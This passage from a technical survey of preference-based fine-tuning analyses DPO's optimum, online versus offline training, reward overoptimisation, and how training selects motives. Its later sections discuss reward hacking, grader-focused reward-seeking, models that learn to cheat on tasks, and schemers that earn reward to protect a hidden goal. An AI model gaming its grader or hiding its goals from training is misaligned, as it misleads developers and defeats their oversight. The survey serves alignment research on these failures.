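Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If the reference model favours the wrong response by 20 to 1 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.55 before the ranking changes. If c, the natural log of that ratio, is 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007. In one training pair, annotators preferred a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service to the reply "You're welcome", and c was 458. At β = 0.1, correcting that ranking would require a loss of about 10^(−20). After training, the average loss on the pair had risen to 3.05, so the policy had moved further from the correct ranking.

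They also tracked 1,000 training comparisons while fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that the reference model got wrong. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

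Chen, Malladi and colleagues conclude that training ends far from the theoretical optimum. Their experiment supports this less directly than it seems to. The dataset records only one choice per pair, so α is unknown, and without it nobody can say how many of the wrong rankings π* would correct. Validation loss also rose, which means the policy got worse at predicting new choices as it fit the training choices more closely. A run that reversed more rankings might therefore not have been closer to π*.

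Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, blame the gradient, which they argue is too small for wrongly ranked pairs and wastefully large for correctly ranked ones. Since every pair starts with the same weight, this criticism applies only later in training. At c = 50 and β = 0.1, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the ranking is about to change. Their method adds an extra target margin only for wrongly ranked pairs. They report higher ranking accuracy and better performance on other tasks, but the method is no longer designed to reach π*, so these results do not show that it gets closer to that policy.

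### Estimating the distance directly

The KL divergence from a policy to the optimum is

KL(π‖π*) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β] + log Z,

where the average is over responses from π. Multiplying it by β gives the shortfall in J, an identity that *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) also proves. Sampling from the policy gives the first term. The difficulty is log Z, but it is possible to trap its value between two bounds.

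The lower bound on log Z uses K responses drawn from any convenient distribution q. Each response gets a weight of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y), and the estimate is the logarithm of the average weight. The average weight equals Z in expectation, but its logarithm is below log Z on average because the logarithm is a concave function. If one of the K responses comes from π* instead, the estimate is above log Z on average, which gives the upper bound. In the running example at β = 1, the true value of log Z is 0.77. With q equal to the reference model, the expected bounds are 0.50 and 1.06 for a single response, and 0.60 and 0.94 for two.

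For a language model, this simple version can need an enormous K, because the reference model may almost never produce the responses that contribute most to Z. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) build the K responses in parallel, one token at a time. A learned "twist" function estimates how promising each unfinished response is. The algorithm copies the promising ones, drops others and corrects the weights to match, so the estimate of Z stays unbiased even if the twist function is poor. For the upper bound, the algorithm starts from one exact sample of π* and keeps it through every round of copying.

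They used the bounds to measure two fine-tuning methods. PPO minimises KL(π‖π*), while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(π*‖π). DPG belongs to a line of work by Korbak, Go and their co-authors, among others, that treats fine-tuning as matching a target distribution.

| Task | PPO, KL(π‖π*) | PPO, KL(π*‖π) | DPG, KL(π‖π*) | DPG, KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
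| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in 15 missing tokens | 19.4 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 4.9 |

On the toxic stories, each method did better than the other on the divergence it minimises. On the other two tasks, DPG came closer to the target on both divergences, although the difference on the reviews is uncertain because PPO's results there varied widely. A divergence of 1 means a typical response from the policy is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under π*. For PPO on the missing tokens, this factor exceeds 200 million. Training therefore did not reach the exact optimum even on a task with 15-token answers.

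These experiments used GPT-2 Medium and a 33-million-parameter story model, on tasks chosen so that exact samples from π* were available. For the first two tasks, the researchers could generate text from the original model and keep each response with a probability equal to the classifier's score. For the third, they could split a passage of the model's own text in two and use the first part as an exact sample from π* given the second. There is no comparably efficient way to sample from π* for a large chat model with a learned reward and a small β. The lower bound on log Z still gives a lower bound on KL(π‖π*) in that case, which can show that a policy is at least a certain distance from the optimum, but not that it is close.

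### The same comparisons, sampled in two ways

Another approach is to change only where the training responses come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained T5 models with the IPO loss, which gives each margin a finite target. The offline version used a fixed dataset of comparisons. The online version first trained a preference model on that same dataset, then used it to label pairs of responses newly generated by the current policy. In place of human judges, a larger preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the original dataset and evaluated the final policies.

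Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat). It also generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The offline version had the benefit of a search over learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online version used one fixed set of these settings.

The online and offline versions of IPO do not have exactly the same optimum, because the optimum depends on the distribution that supplies the comparisons, and online training keeps changing that distribution. Some of the gap between the two versions could therefore exist even if training reached both optima exactly. Tang and colleagues tested several more familiar explanations, and most of them did not account for the gap.

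To test whether online training does better because the policy sees a wider variety of responses, every pair from an online run was saved and reused as an offline dataset. In the original order, the pairs necessarily reproduced the online run. In a random order, the same labelled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chat task, where they closed most of the gap to online training. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm. Training therefore seems to need pairs that roughly match the current policy, but they can come from a slightly earlier version of it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) deliberately trains on such pairs by updating the model that writes the responses only once every s training steps.

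Offline training on pairs of better responses, generated by a finished online policy, also barely improved on the starting model. Tang and colleagues consider this a failure of the theory, which they take to predict a policy better than the one that generated the data. However, IPO's optimum reweights the reference model, not the policy that generated the data, so even the exact solution is not guaranteed to beat that policy. The most useful offline pairs contained at least one response from the starting model, which makes them close to on-policy early in training.

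Offline policies wrote worse responses than online policies, even though they were better at telling good responses from bad. Their margins classified 60–70% of the original comparisons correctly, compared with about half for online policies. Among the offline policies, this accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate. The gap between online and offline policies narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Replacing IPO with plain imitation of the winning response left a gap on two of three tasks, but under that loss the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the importance of the data's order depends on the loss.

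A policy at the optimum should rank its own samples correctly. None of the trained policies did so significantly better than chance, and Tang and colleagues infer that all of them were probably far from optimal. But a policy could fail this test even if its KL divergence from the optimum were small, because two samples from a well-trained policy may be almost equally good, and a tiny error in their log-probabilities can then reverse the ranking.

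### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF with direct training in a setting where theory predicts no gap. As noted earlier, exact RLHF and exact direct training have the same solutions when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds however little data there is. A reward model trained on the dataset also cannot add information about people's preferences. Online training therefore has no obvious advantage, although two runs with the same set of solutions can still reach different ones.

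One experiment compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models to summarise online posts. The online version used a reward model that started from the same checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same comparisons and had just one extra layer. Each new training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 summaries sampled for a prompt. With the same settings and number of steps, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant with less human data.

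Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels. It raised the policy's score on an objective that combines fit to the human comparisons with a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples, so the offline policy had not reached the optimum of that objective. The offline policy may still have minimised the DPO loss, which contains no such estimate.

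Swamy and colleagues found evidence against five explanations, though they accept that they have not conclusively ruled them out:

- **Fresh samples carry extra information.** The labels came from a reward model trained on the original comparisons, so the samples added no new human preferences.
- **Offline training controls the distance from the reference model badly.** Coverage theory predicts such a problem, but both versions used the same regulariser, and in earlier work adding a KL penalty to DPO had not closed the gap.
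- **Extra samples make the optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** An online round still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.
- **Reward models generalise better to new responses.** They did, but they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so the question became why they learned better from the same data.

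Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, much as Shi and colleagues argued that a reward is a simpler function than its optimal policy. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

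If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, an online round added about one point at most. They then replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written reference. A judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online round gave no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the policy had not reached its ceiling.

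Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result can be explained more simply. A reward model without access to the reference summary will label new samples badly, and online training on bad labels should not help, regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. A difference in difficulty also does not explain why training on Tang and colleagues' data did worse when the order was shuffled. Those pairs already carried the preference model's labels, so the benefit of an easily learned judge was available in any order. The order of the data therefore seems to matter as well as the quality of the labels.

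### Later comparisons

The advantage of online training depends on the setting. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to a protein model and reports that online and offline training were almost equal with a budget of 100 scored samples. With 1,000, online training reached an average structural similarity score of 0.71, while offline training stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The oracle scored each new sample, so online training gained new information, unlike in the two language-model studies.

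*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite on Danish tasks with a 9-billion-parameter language model. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points and kept the gain, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The paper's explanation is that online training exploits the reward model's biases as the policy changes, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset.

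*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that model size can reverse the ranking of online and offline methods. On school mathematics problems, online reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, while using 46 times the compute. With 1.5 billion parameters it did best, scoring 58.0% against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the larger model finding enough correct solutions to learn from. It also compared 20 variants of DPO at the larger size, with five runs of each. Only SimPO, which drops the reference model, differed significantly from ordinary DPO, and it did worse. Changing the loss, and with it the theoretical optimum, often made too little difference to detect, though five runs per variant would miss small differences.

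## When stopping short of the optimum gives a better model

The policy π* is optimal for the proxy reward, not for the true one. Training often raises both rewards at first, but later the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stopping before the optimum can then produce a better model than reaching it.

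### A proxy that is wrong about one response

In this example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are still 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so the proxy is accurate for A and B but much too high for C. The table gives the average rewards of the exact optimum as β falls, for the usual reference model and for one in which C is rare (probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for A, B and C).

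| β | Proxy, usual reference | True, usual reference | Proxy, C rare | True, C rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.06 | −0.31 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 0.79 | 1.23 | −0.50 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | −1.05 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.98 | −1.94 | 1.79 | −1.37 |

With the usual reference model, the true reward falls from the start as β decreases, so no β gives a better model than the reference. When C is rare, the true reward peaks at β ≈ 0.79, and the optimum is worse than the reference model when β is below about 0.45.

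Differentiating the formula for π* explains both patterns. As 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward over the policy's own responses. Optimising harder therefore helps only while responses with higher proxy reward still tend to have higher true reward. At the reference model, the covariance is −0.15 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

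An error like the one about C can come from a single comparison. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. There is a 27% chance that they prefer the third. If they do, its best-fitting reward is infinite because it has never lost a comparison, so the KL-regularised optimum always gives this response.

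### Measurements of the rise and fall

Later experiments followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against each proxy separately with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

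Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π_ref). The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and has vanished at twice that distance. Under the second, it vanishes at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting model.

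Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data both reduced overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the reward model saw in training. Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, optimisation is inefficient but never harmful, because each extra point of proxy reward adds a fixed fraction of a point of true reward on average.

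DPO's results follow a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, at seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Most runs with a weak KL constraint peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the smallest model declined most. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate, so a developer cannot use them to decide when to stop.

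More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of m normal draws is on average only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. They also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

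The experiments testing the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward fitted √log M with an R² of 0.992, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990. √M fitted much worse, at 0.803. The data therefore support quickly diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the law still needs testing with human preferences and policy training.

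The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the constructed method, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the average true reward. A reversal requires a proxy that is overconfident about some responses, as in the example with C.

### How a KL penalty resembles early stopping

In their PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

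Under the natural policy gradient, stopping early can be equivalent to choosing a larger penalty coefficient β. With one logit per response and no penalty, the policy after time t is proportional to π_ref exp(tr), which is the optimum for β = 1/t. With a penalty, the policy at time t is the optimum for a coefficient of β/(1 − e^(−βt)), so it follows the same path but slows down and converges to π*. If the true reward peaks along this path, stopping at the peak gives the same policy as training to the optimum with the right β.

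Plain gradient ascent follows a different path, and in the example it does much better. Training starts from the reference model in which C is rare, with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty. After ten steps the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.07, 0.93 and 0.01, and the true reward is 0.91. The true reward peaks at about 0.99 after roughly 150 steps, then falls towards −2 as C becomes dominant. Stopping anywhere between the tenth step and the peak gives a better model than the exact KL-regularised optimum at any β, whose true reward never exceeds 0.54.

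Gradient ascent changes the probability of rare responses slowly, which helps here because the proxy's only error is about a rare response. The same slowness is an obstacle when the rare response is a good one.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the reference model.

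Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. Responses with proxy rewards above t then contribute at least 10 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is about 0.01 at t = 10,000 and 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty approaches zero as the policy targets rarer and more extreme errors. If the original probability of exceeding t were e^(−t), raising it to 10/t would require a divergence of about 10, however large t was.

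The formula for π* also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising sum Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, and for such a reward this average is infinite at every β. The objective then has no optimum, so a stopping rule is needed to get any policy. A real language model has a finite number of possible responses, so Z is finite, but the optimal policy may still depend almost entirely on a few absurdly high scores.

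If instead the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then the optimum's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Stopping early would then only lower the true reward. The paper notes, however, that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

The paper also tested two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. A search for adversarial text found some high scores, but the text was so improbable that producing the best example 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. A response with a probability of one in 100 million is unlikely to turn up in a run that samples a few million responses.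 Bounding the reward rules out the failure in theory as well.

### Changing the objective

Another approach is to design an objective whose optimum is less sensitive to errors in the reward. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a policy's responses is at most

√(C(π) ε²), where C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

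with the average in C(π) taken over responses from π. In the example with C rare, ε² is 0.01 × 4² = 0.16. A policy that always answers C has C(π) = 100, so the bound is 4, exactly the size of the error. Its KL divergence is only log 100 ≈ 4.6, because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio.

The chi-squared divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalising it directly limits how much the reward model's error can matter. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for this reason that it should replace or supplement the KL penalty. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the optimum is

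π(y) = π_ref(y) max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β},

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability ratio now grows linearly with the reward. For rewards between 0 and 2 and β = 0.1, it can be at most about 20, whereas a KL penalty allows ratios of up to e^20, or about 500 million.

Their method, χPO, applies this to DPO by replacing log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared optimum can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the response's reward then cannot be recovered from its ratio. If the network can represent the new optimum and its implicit rewards are bounded, χPO is guaranteed to perform comparably to any policy that the reference model covers well, whereas guarantees for DPO require global coverage. Huang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation is partly a fault of the algorithm, and they give an example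 in which no β makes DPO perform comparably to χPO.

In the three-response example with C rare, the chi-squared optimum reaches a true reward of 0.85 at β = 0.41, compared with at most 0.54 under a KL penalty. The error still affects it at β = 0.01, where it always answers C. With the usual reference model, true reward falls from the start under either penalty because the covariance has the wrong sign.

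Pessimistic methods judge each policy by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well, so a response gains little from a high score that few comparisons support. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that under certain conditions one such method reduces to DPO plus a supervised term, much like the one that protects chosen responses from losing probability. They note that, unlike β, this term changes the direction of each comparison's gradient. Huang and colleagues object that the guarantee requires a convexity property that language models lack, and prove that the combined loss can fail without it. Zhu and colleagues instead correct the reward model by gradually replacing the recorded winners with the model's own predicted probabilities, so pairs with few comparisons have little influence.

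### Choosing how hard to optimise at inference time

Best-of-n sampling makes the trade-off easy to study, because n alone sets how hard it optimises. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound its shortfall in true reward relative to a comparison policy π. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C(π)/n + √(n ε²).

The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model greatly overrates. With C(π) = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. The best possible guarantee for any method is of order √(C(π) ε²), or about 0.03, and best-of-n provably cannot always match it, even with the ideal n.

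Their alternative uses the samples to draw a response from approximately the chi-squared optimum. For a fixed β, its guarantee does not worsen as n grows. As n increased in tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy did not show this decline. The ideal β still depends on ε and C(π), which a developer usually doesn't know.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to find the best stopping point directly. They state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. The theorem doesn't hold for every bounded true reward. For example, four responses could have increasing proxy rewards, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and probabilities of about 0.91, 0.09, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹. The average true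 reward would then be 0.09 at n = 1, 0.99 at n = 100, almost 0 at n = 1,000,000 and almost 1 at n = 10¹⁰. The result does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases, which may be a fair approximation for many reward models.

When the true reward has a single peak, their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it by solving for the point where the reward's derivative is zero. For a softened version of best-of-n, that point is where the covariance between the proxy's percentile and the true reward is zero, much as in the example. In one experiment, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a larger gold model. HedgeTune found the peak when the gold reward rose and then fell, and when the proxy was misleading throughout, its solution was to leave the starting model unchanged. However, HedgeTune needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses.

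### Is a tuned stopping point a safeguard?

Early stopping limits every kind of change at once, so a developer can use it without knowing where the proxy is wrong. It is also easy to do, because the developer can save checkpoints during a run and have people compare them. Choosing among twenty checkpoints gives the policy far less opportunity to exploit the evaluators' mistakes than training on their scores would.

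The objection is that the stopping point protects only against errors that the evaluation can detect. Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues all located the peak using the gold reward, which developers do not have. If the evaluators share the proxy's mistake about C, they will see steady improvement and let the run continue. Even a perfect measure of average quality can hide a problem. At the best β in the example, C has risen from 1% of responses to 6%, yet a sample of twenty responses would contain no C 29% of the time. A setting that suits one prompt can also harm another. At β = 0.79, the true reward with the usual reference model has dropped from 0.10 to −0.50.

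This objection is sound, but it applies to the alternative objectives too, because choosing their β also requires some measure of true reward. They can, however, allow a wider margin for error. The table compares the methods in the example where C is rare.

| Method | Best setting | True reward | Probability of C | Worse than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, exact optimum | β ≈ 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.06 | β below 0.45 |
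| Chi-squared penalty, exact optimum | β = 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.05 | β below 0.053 |
| Best-of-n | n = 6 | 0.78 | 0.06 | n of 24 or more |
| Plain gradient ascent | About 150 steps | 0.99 | 0.003 | After several hundred steps |

Setting β too low can make the model worse than no training. This happens at slightly more than half the best value of β with a KL penalty, but only at slightly more than an eighth with a chi-squared penalty. Early-stopped gradient ascent does best, but only because the proxy's one error is about a response that the reference model rarely gives. If the error were about a common response, this advantage would shrink, and a developer who knew only the proxy scores could not tell which case applied.

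## Which of several equally rewarded behaviours training strengthens

Suppose two language models solve every coding task in their training. One aims to do what the user wants, while the other works out what the grader, the program that scores its answers, will accept. Both earn full reward, but they may act differently when the grader makes mistakes or is absent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second model a reward-seeker in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two models differ in motive, which here means a pattern of computation that steers a model's responses towards some result and doesn't imply feelings.

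Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had no concept of a grader but learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game because this scored points. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for instance if it decides not to cheat on a test only because the grader would probably notice.

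The formula for π* only partly determines the model's motive. If a model writes out its reasoning, a solution that mentions the grader and one that mentions the user are different responses. When they earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference model. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of the two is optimal. If the motive doesn't show in the text, two networks with different motives can assign the same probability to every response to the training prompts. They then have the same J at every β, but can still respond differently to unfamiliar prompts.

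### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a trained model need not have reward as its goal. In policy-gradient training, reward is a number that scales an update to the weights, so a high reward strengthens whatever computations produced the response. If a robot picks up litter because one part of its network detects litter and another part then moves the arm, reward strengthens the link between the two, even if the network doesn't represent reward.

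This shows only that reward need not become a goal. Højmark and colleagues expect it to become one as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards earns reward under almost any reward function, whereas a habit learned for one task may be useless for the next. Developers usually remove an unintended strategy by adding training tasks on which it fails, but a competent reward-seeker doesn't fail on any task that the grader scores. When the grader makes mistakes, a reward-seeker can score higher than a model that does what its developers intended.

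The two arguments are compatible. If reasoning about the grader produces highly rewarded responses, Turner's mechanism will strengthen that reasoning. The result depends on whether the model already reasons this way sometimes and how much extra reward this reasoning brings.

The behavioural selection model combines these two considerations. It treats a language model as a collection of cognitive patterns that compete for influence over its actions. As *Physics of RL* summarises it, a pattern that correlates with high reward becomes more common during training. A prior covers everything else that affects the outcome, including what the language model learned in pretraining and how simple each pattern is to represent.

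At least three kinds of model could earn the maximum reward: a reward-seeker, a schemer, and a patchwork of narrow habits that together cover the training tasks. A schemer has some other long-term goal and earns reward so that training will leave that goal alone. If all three earn the same reward, selection cannot separate them, and the outcome depends on the prior. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes it likelier on a simple count. But a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the current task, which makes it slower than a reward-seeker, and habits are faster than both. Habits, however, give no guidance on an unfamiliar task. Nobody has put reliable numbers on these considerations, so this analysis is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for predicting which kind of model training will produce.

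The prior matters even when the rewards differ, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this applies to motives, because exploration determines which ones the reward function evaluates. A model may finish training without learning a high-reward hack simply because it never tried it.

### The covariance rule

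The selection half of the model has an exact form when training reweights responses directly, as the natural policy gradient does with one logit per response. Each response's probability then changes at the rate

dπ(y)/dt = π(y)(r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward. Let z(y) be 1 if a response shows some trait and 0 if it does not. The trait's frequency is f = Σ π(y)z(y), so

df/dt = Σ π(y) z(y)(r(y) − r̄) = Cov(z, r).

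A trait's frequency changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with reward. Biologists use the same rule, a form of the Price equation, to describe natural selection. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals f(1 − f) times the difference between the average reward with the trait and without it, where f is the trait's frequency.

If 30% of responses use British spelling and succeed as often as the rest, their share stays at 30%. If 90% of responses fail, 6% succeed by focusing on the task and 4% succeed by focusing on the grader, the grader-focused share initially rises at a rate of 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, because those responses all succeed. The task-focused share rises in the same proportion, so training ends with 60% task-focused and 40% grader-focused responses.

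A trait that is uncorrelated with reward at the start can still spread if the correlation later becomes positive. Suppose 10% of responses reason about the grader. Half of these receive a reward of 1 and half receive 0, while every other response receives 0.5. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is initially zero. But reweighting favours the grader-focused responses with reward 1 over those with reward 0, so the average reward of the grader-focused group rises above 0.5. The group's share of all responses reaches 29% after 4 units of time and 89% after 10. These are also its shares at π* for β = 0.25 and β = 0.1, because exact reweighting for a time t gives the optimum for β = 1/t. A motive that leads to widely varying rewards can therefore displace one that reliably leads to average rewards.

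### When the commoner motive wins

Plain gradient ascent does not preserve the ratio of equally rewarded responses, as the earlier example with B and C showed. The research group Geodesic uses the same equation as a toy model of how a model's starting motives affect what it learns. For two motives a and b that both earn r,

d/dt log(π_a/π_b) = (π_a − π_b)(r − r̄).

The more common motive's lead therefore keeps growing. In the example that starts with 6% task-focused and 4% grader-focused successes, the shares are 91% and 8% by the time 99% of responses succeed. If the starting shares were swapped, the grader-focused share would reach 91% and the task-focused share 8%.

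If the two motives start equally common, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but a real run only estimates the gradient from sampled responses. Geodesic simulated such runs with a method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. Twenty runs from the same starting point ended with different mixtures of the two equally rewarded actions. The mixtures varied less with larger groups and a lower learning rate.

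If two equally rewarded motives each account for 5% of responses, a group of eight responses will contain more of one than the other 49% of the time. Training then strengthens the more common motive by a larger amount, which makes it likelier to appear in the next group. Two runs with the same starting model and reward function could therefore end with different motives because of their random seeds. An average over many seeds might show an even split between the motives even though hardly any single run ended that way.

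These simulations have only three possible actions, and Geodesic does not present them as evidence about language models. They show that a single training run may be a poor guide to what the same recipe would usually produce.

A favourable start gives less protection when the unwanted behaviour earns more reward. Geodesic also considered a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could pass all of them by cheating, for average rewards of 0.8 and 1. When cheating was initially rare, the model learned the honest solution first and switched to cheating much later. As a rough estimate from the formula for waiting times, cheating takes about 270 units of time to reach half of responses if it starts at 1% and the rest are honest attempts, and about 2,530 if it starts at 0.1%. In some runs with sampled responses, the model found the cheat much earlier because it happened to sample it in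 the first few steps.

The same equation applies to motives that are not visible in the response. Suppose a model acts on pattern k with probability p(k), and the pattern leads to action a with probability π(a|k). The pattern's effective reward is Σ π(a|k)r(a), the average reward of the actions it leads to. Geodesic gave an aligned and a misaligned pattern the same action probabilities in training but different ones elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixtures had indistinguishable success rates in training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern generalised well. The group also points to experiments in which Barzdukas and colleagues built such mixtures into language models by supervised fine-tuning and then saw similar learning under reinforcement learning. Because the mixtures were artificial, the experiments show only that this can happen and leave open whether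 it does in ordinary training.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* tests a similar equation on a much larger scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become under GRPO from its frequency after supervised fine-tuning, π, and the advantage it has under the reward function. If L is the behaviour's log-odds and g is its advantage over the alternative,

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π),

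where κη is a learning constant for the training recipe. The report calls this a replicator equation, the biologists' name for exact reweighting. But under exact reweighting L would change in proportion to g alone. The extra factor π(1 − π) comes from plain gradient ascent, and it makes the log-odds of a behaviour at 1% grow 25 times more slowly than those of a behaviour at 50%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related equation, with random noise, for the competition between responses that follow the same strategy.

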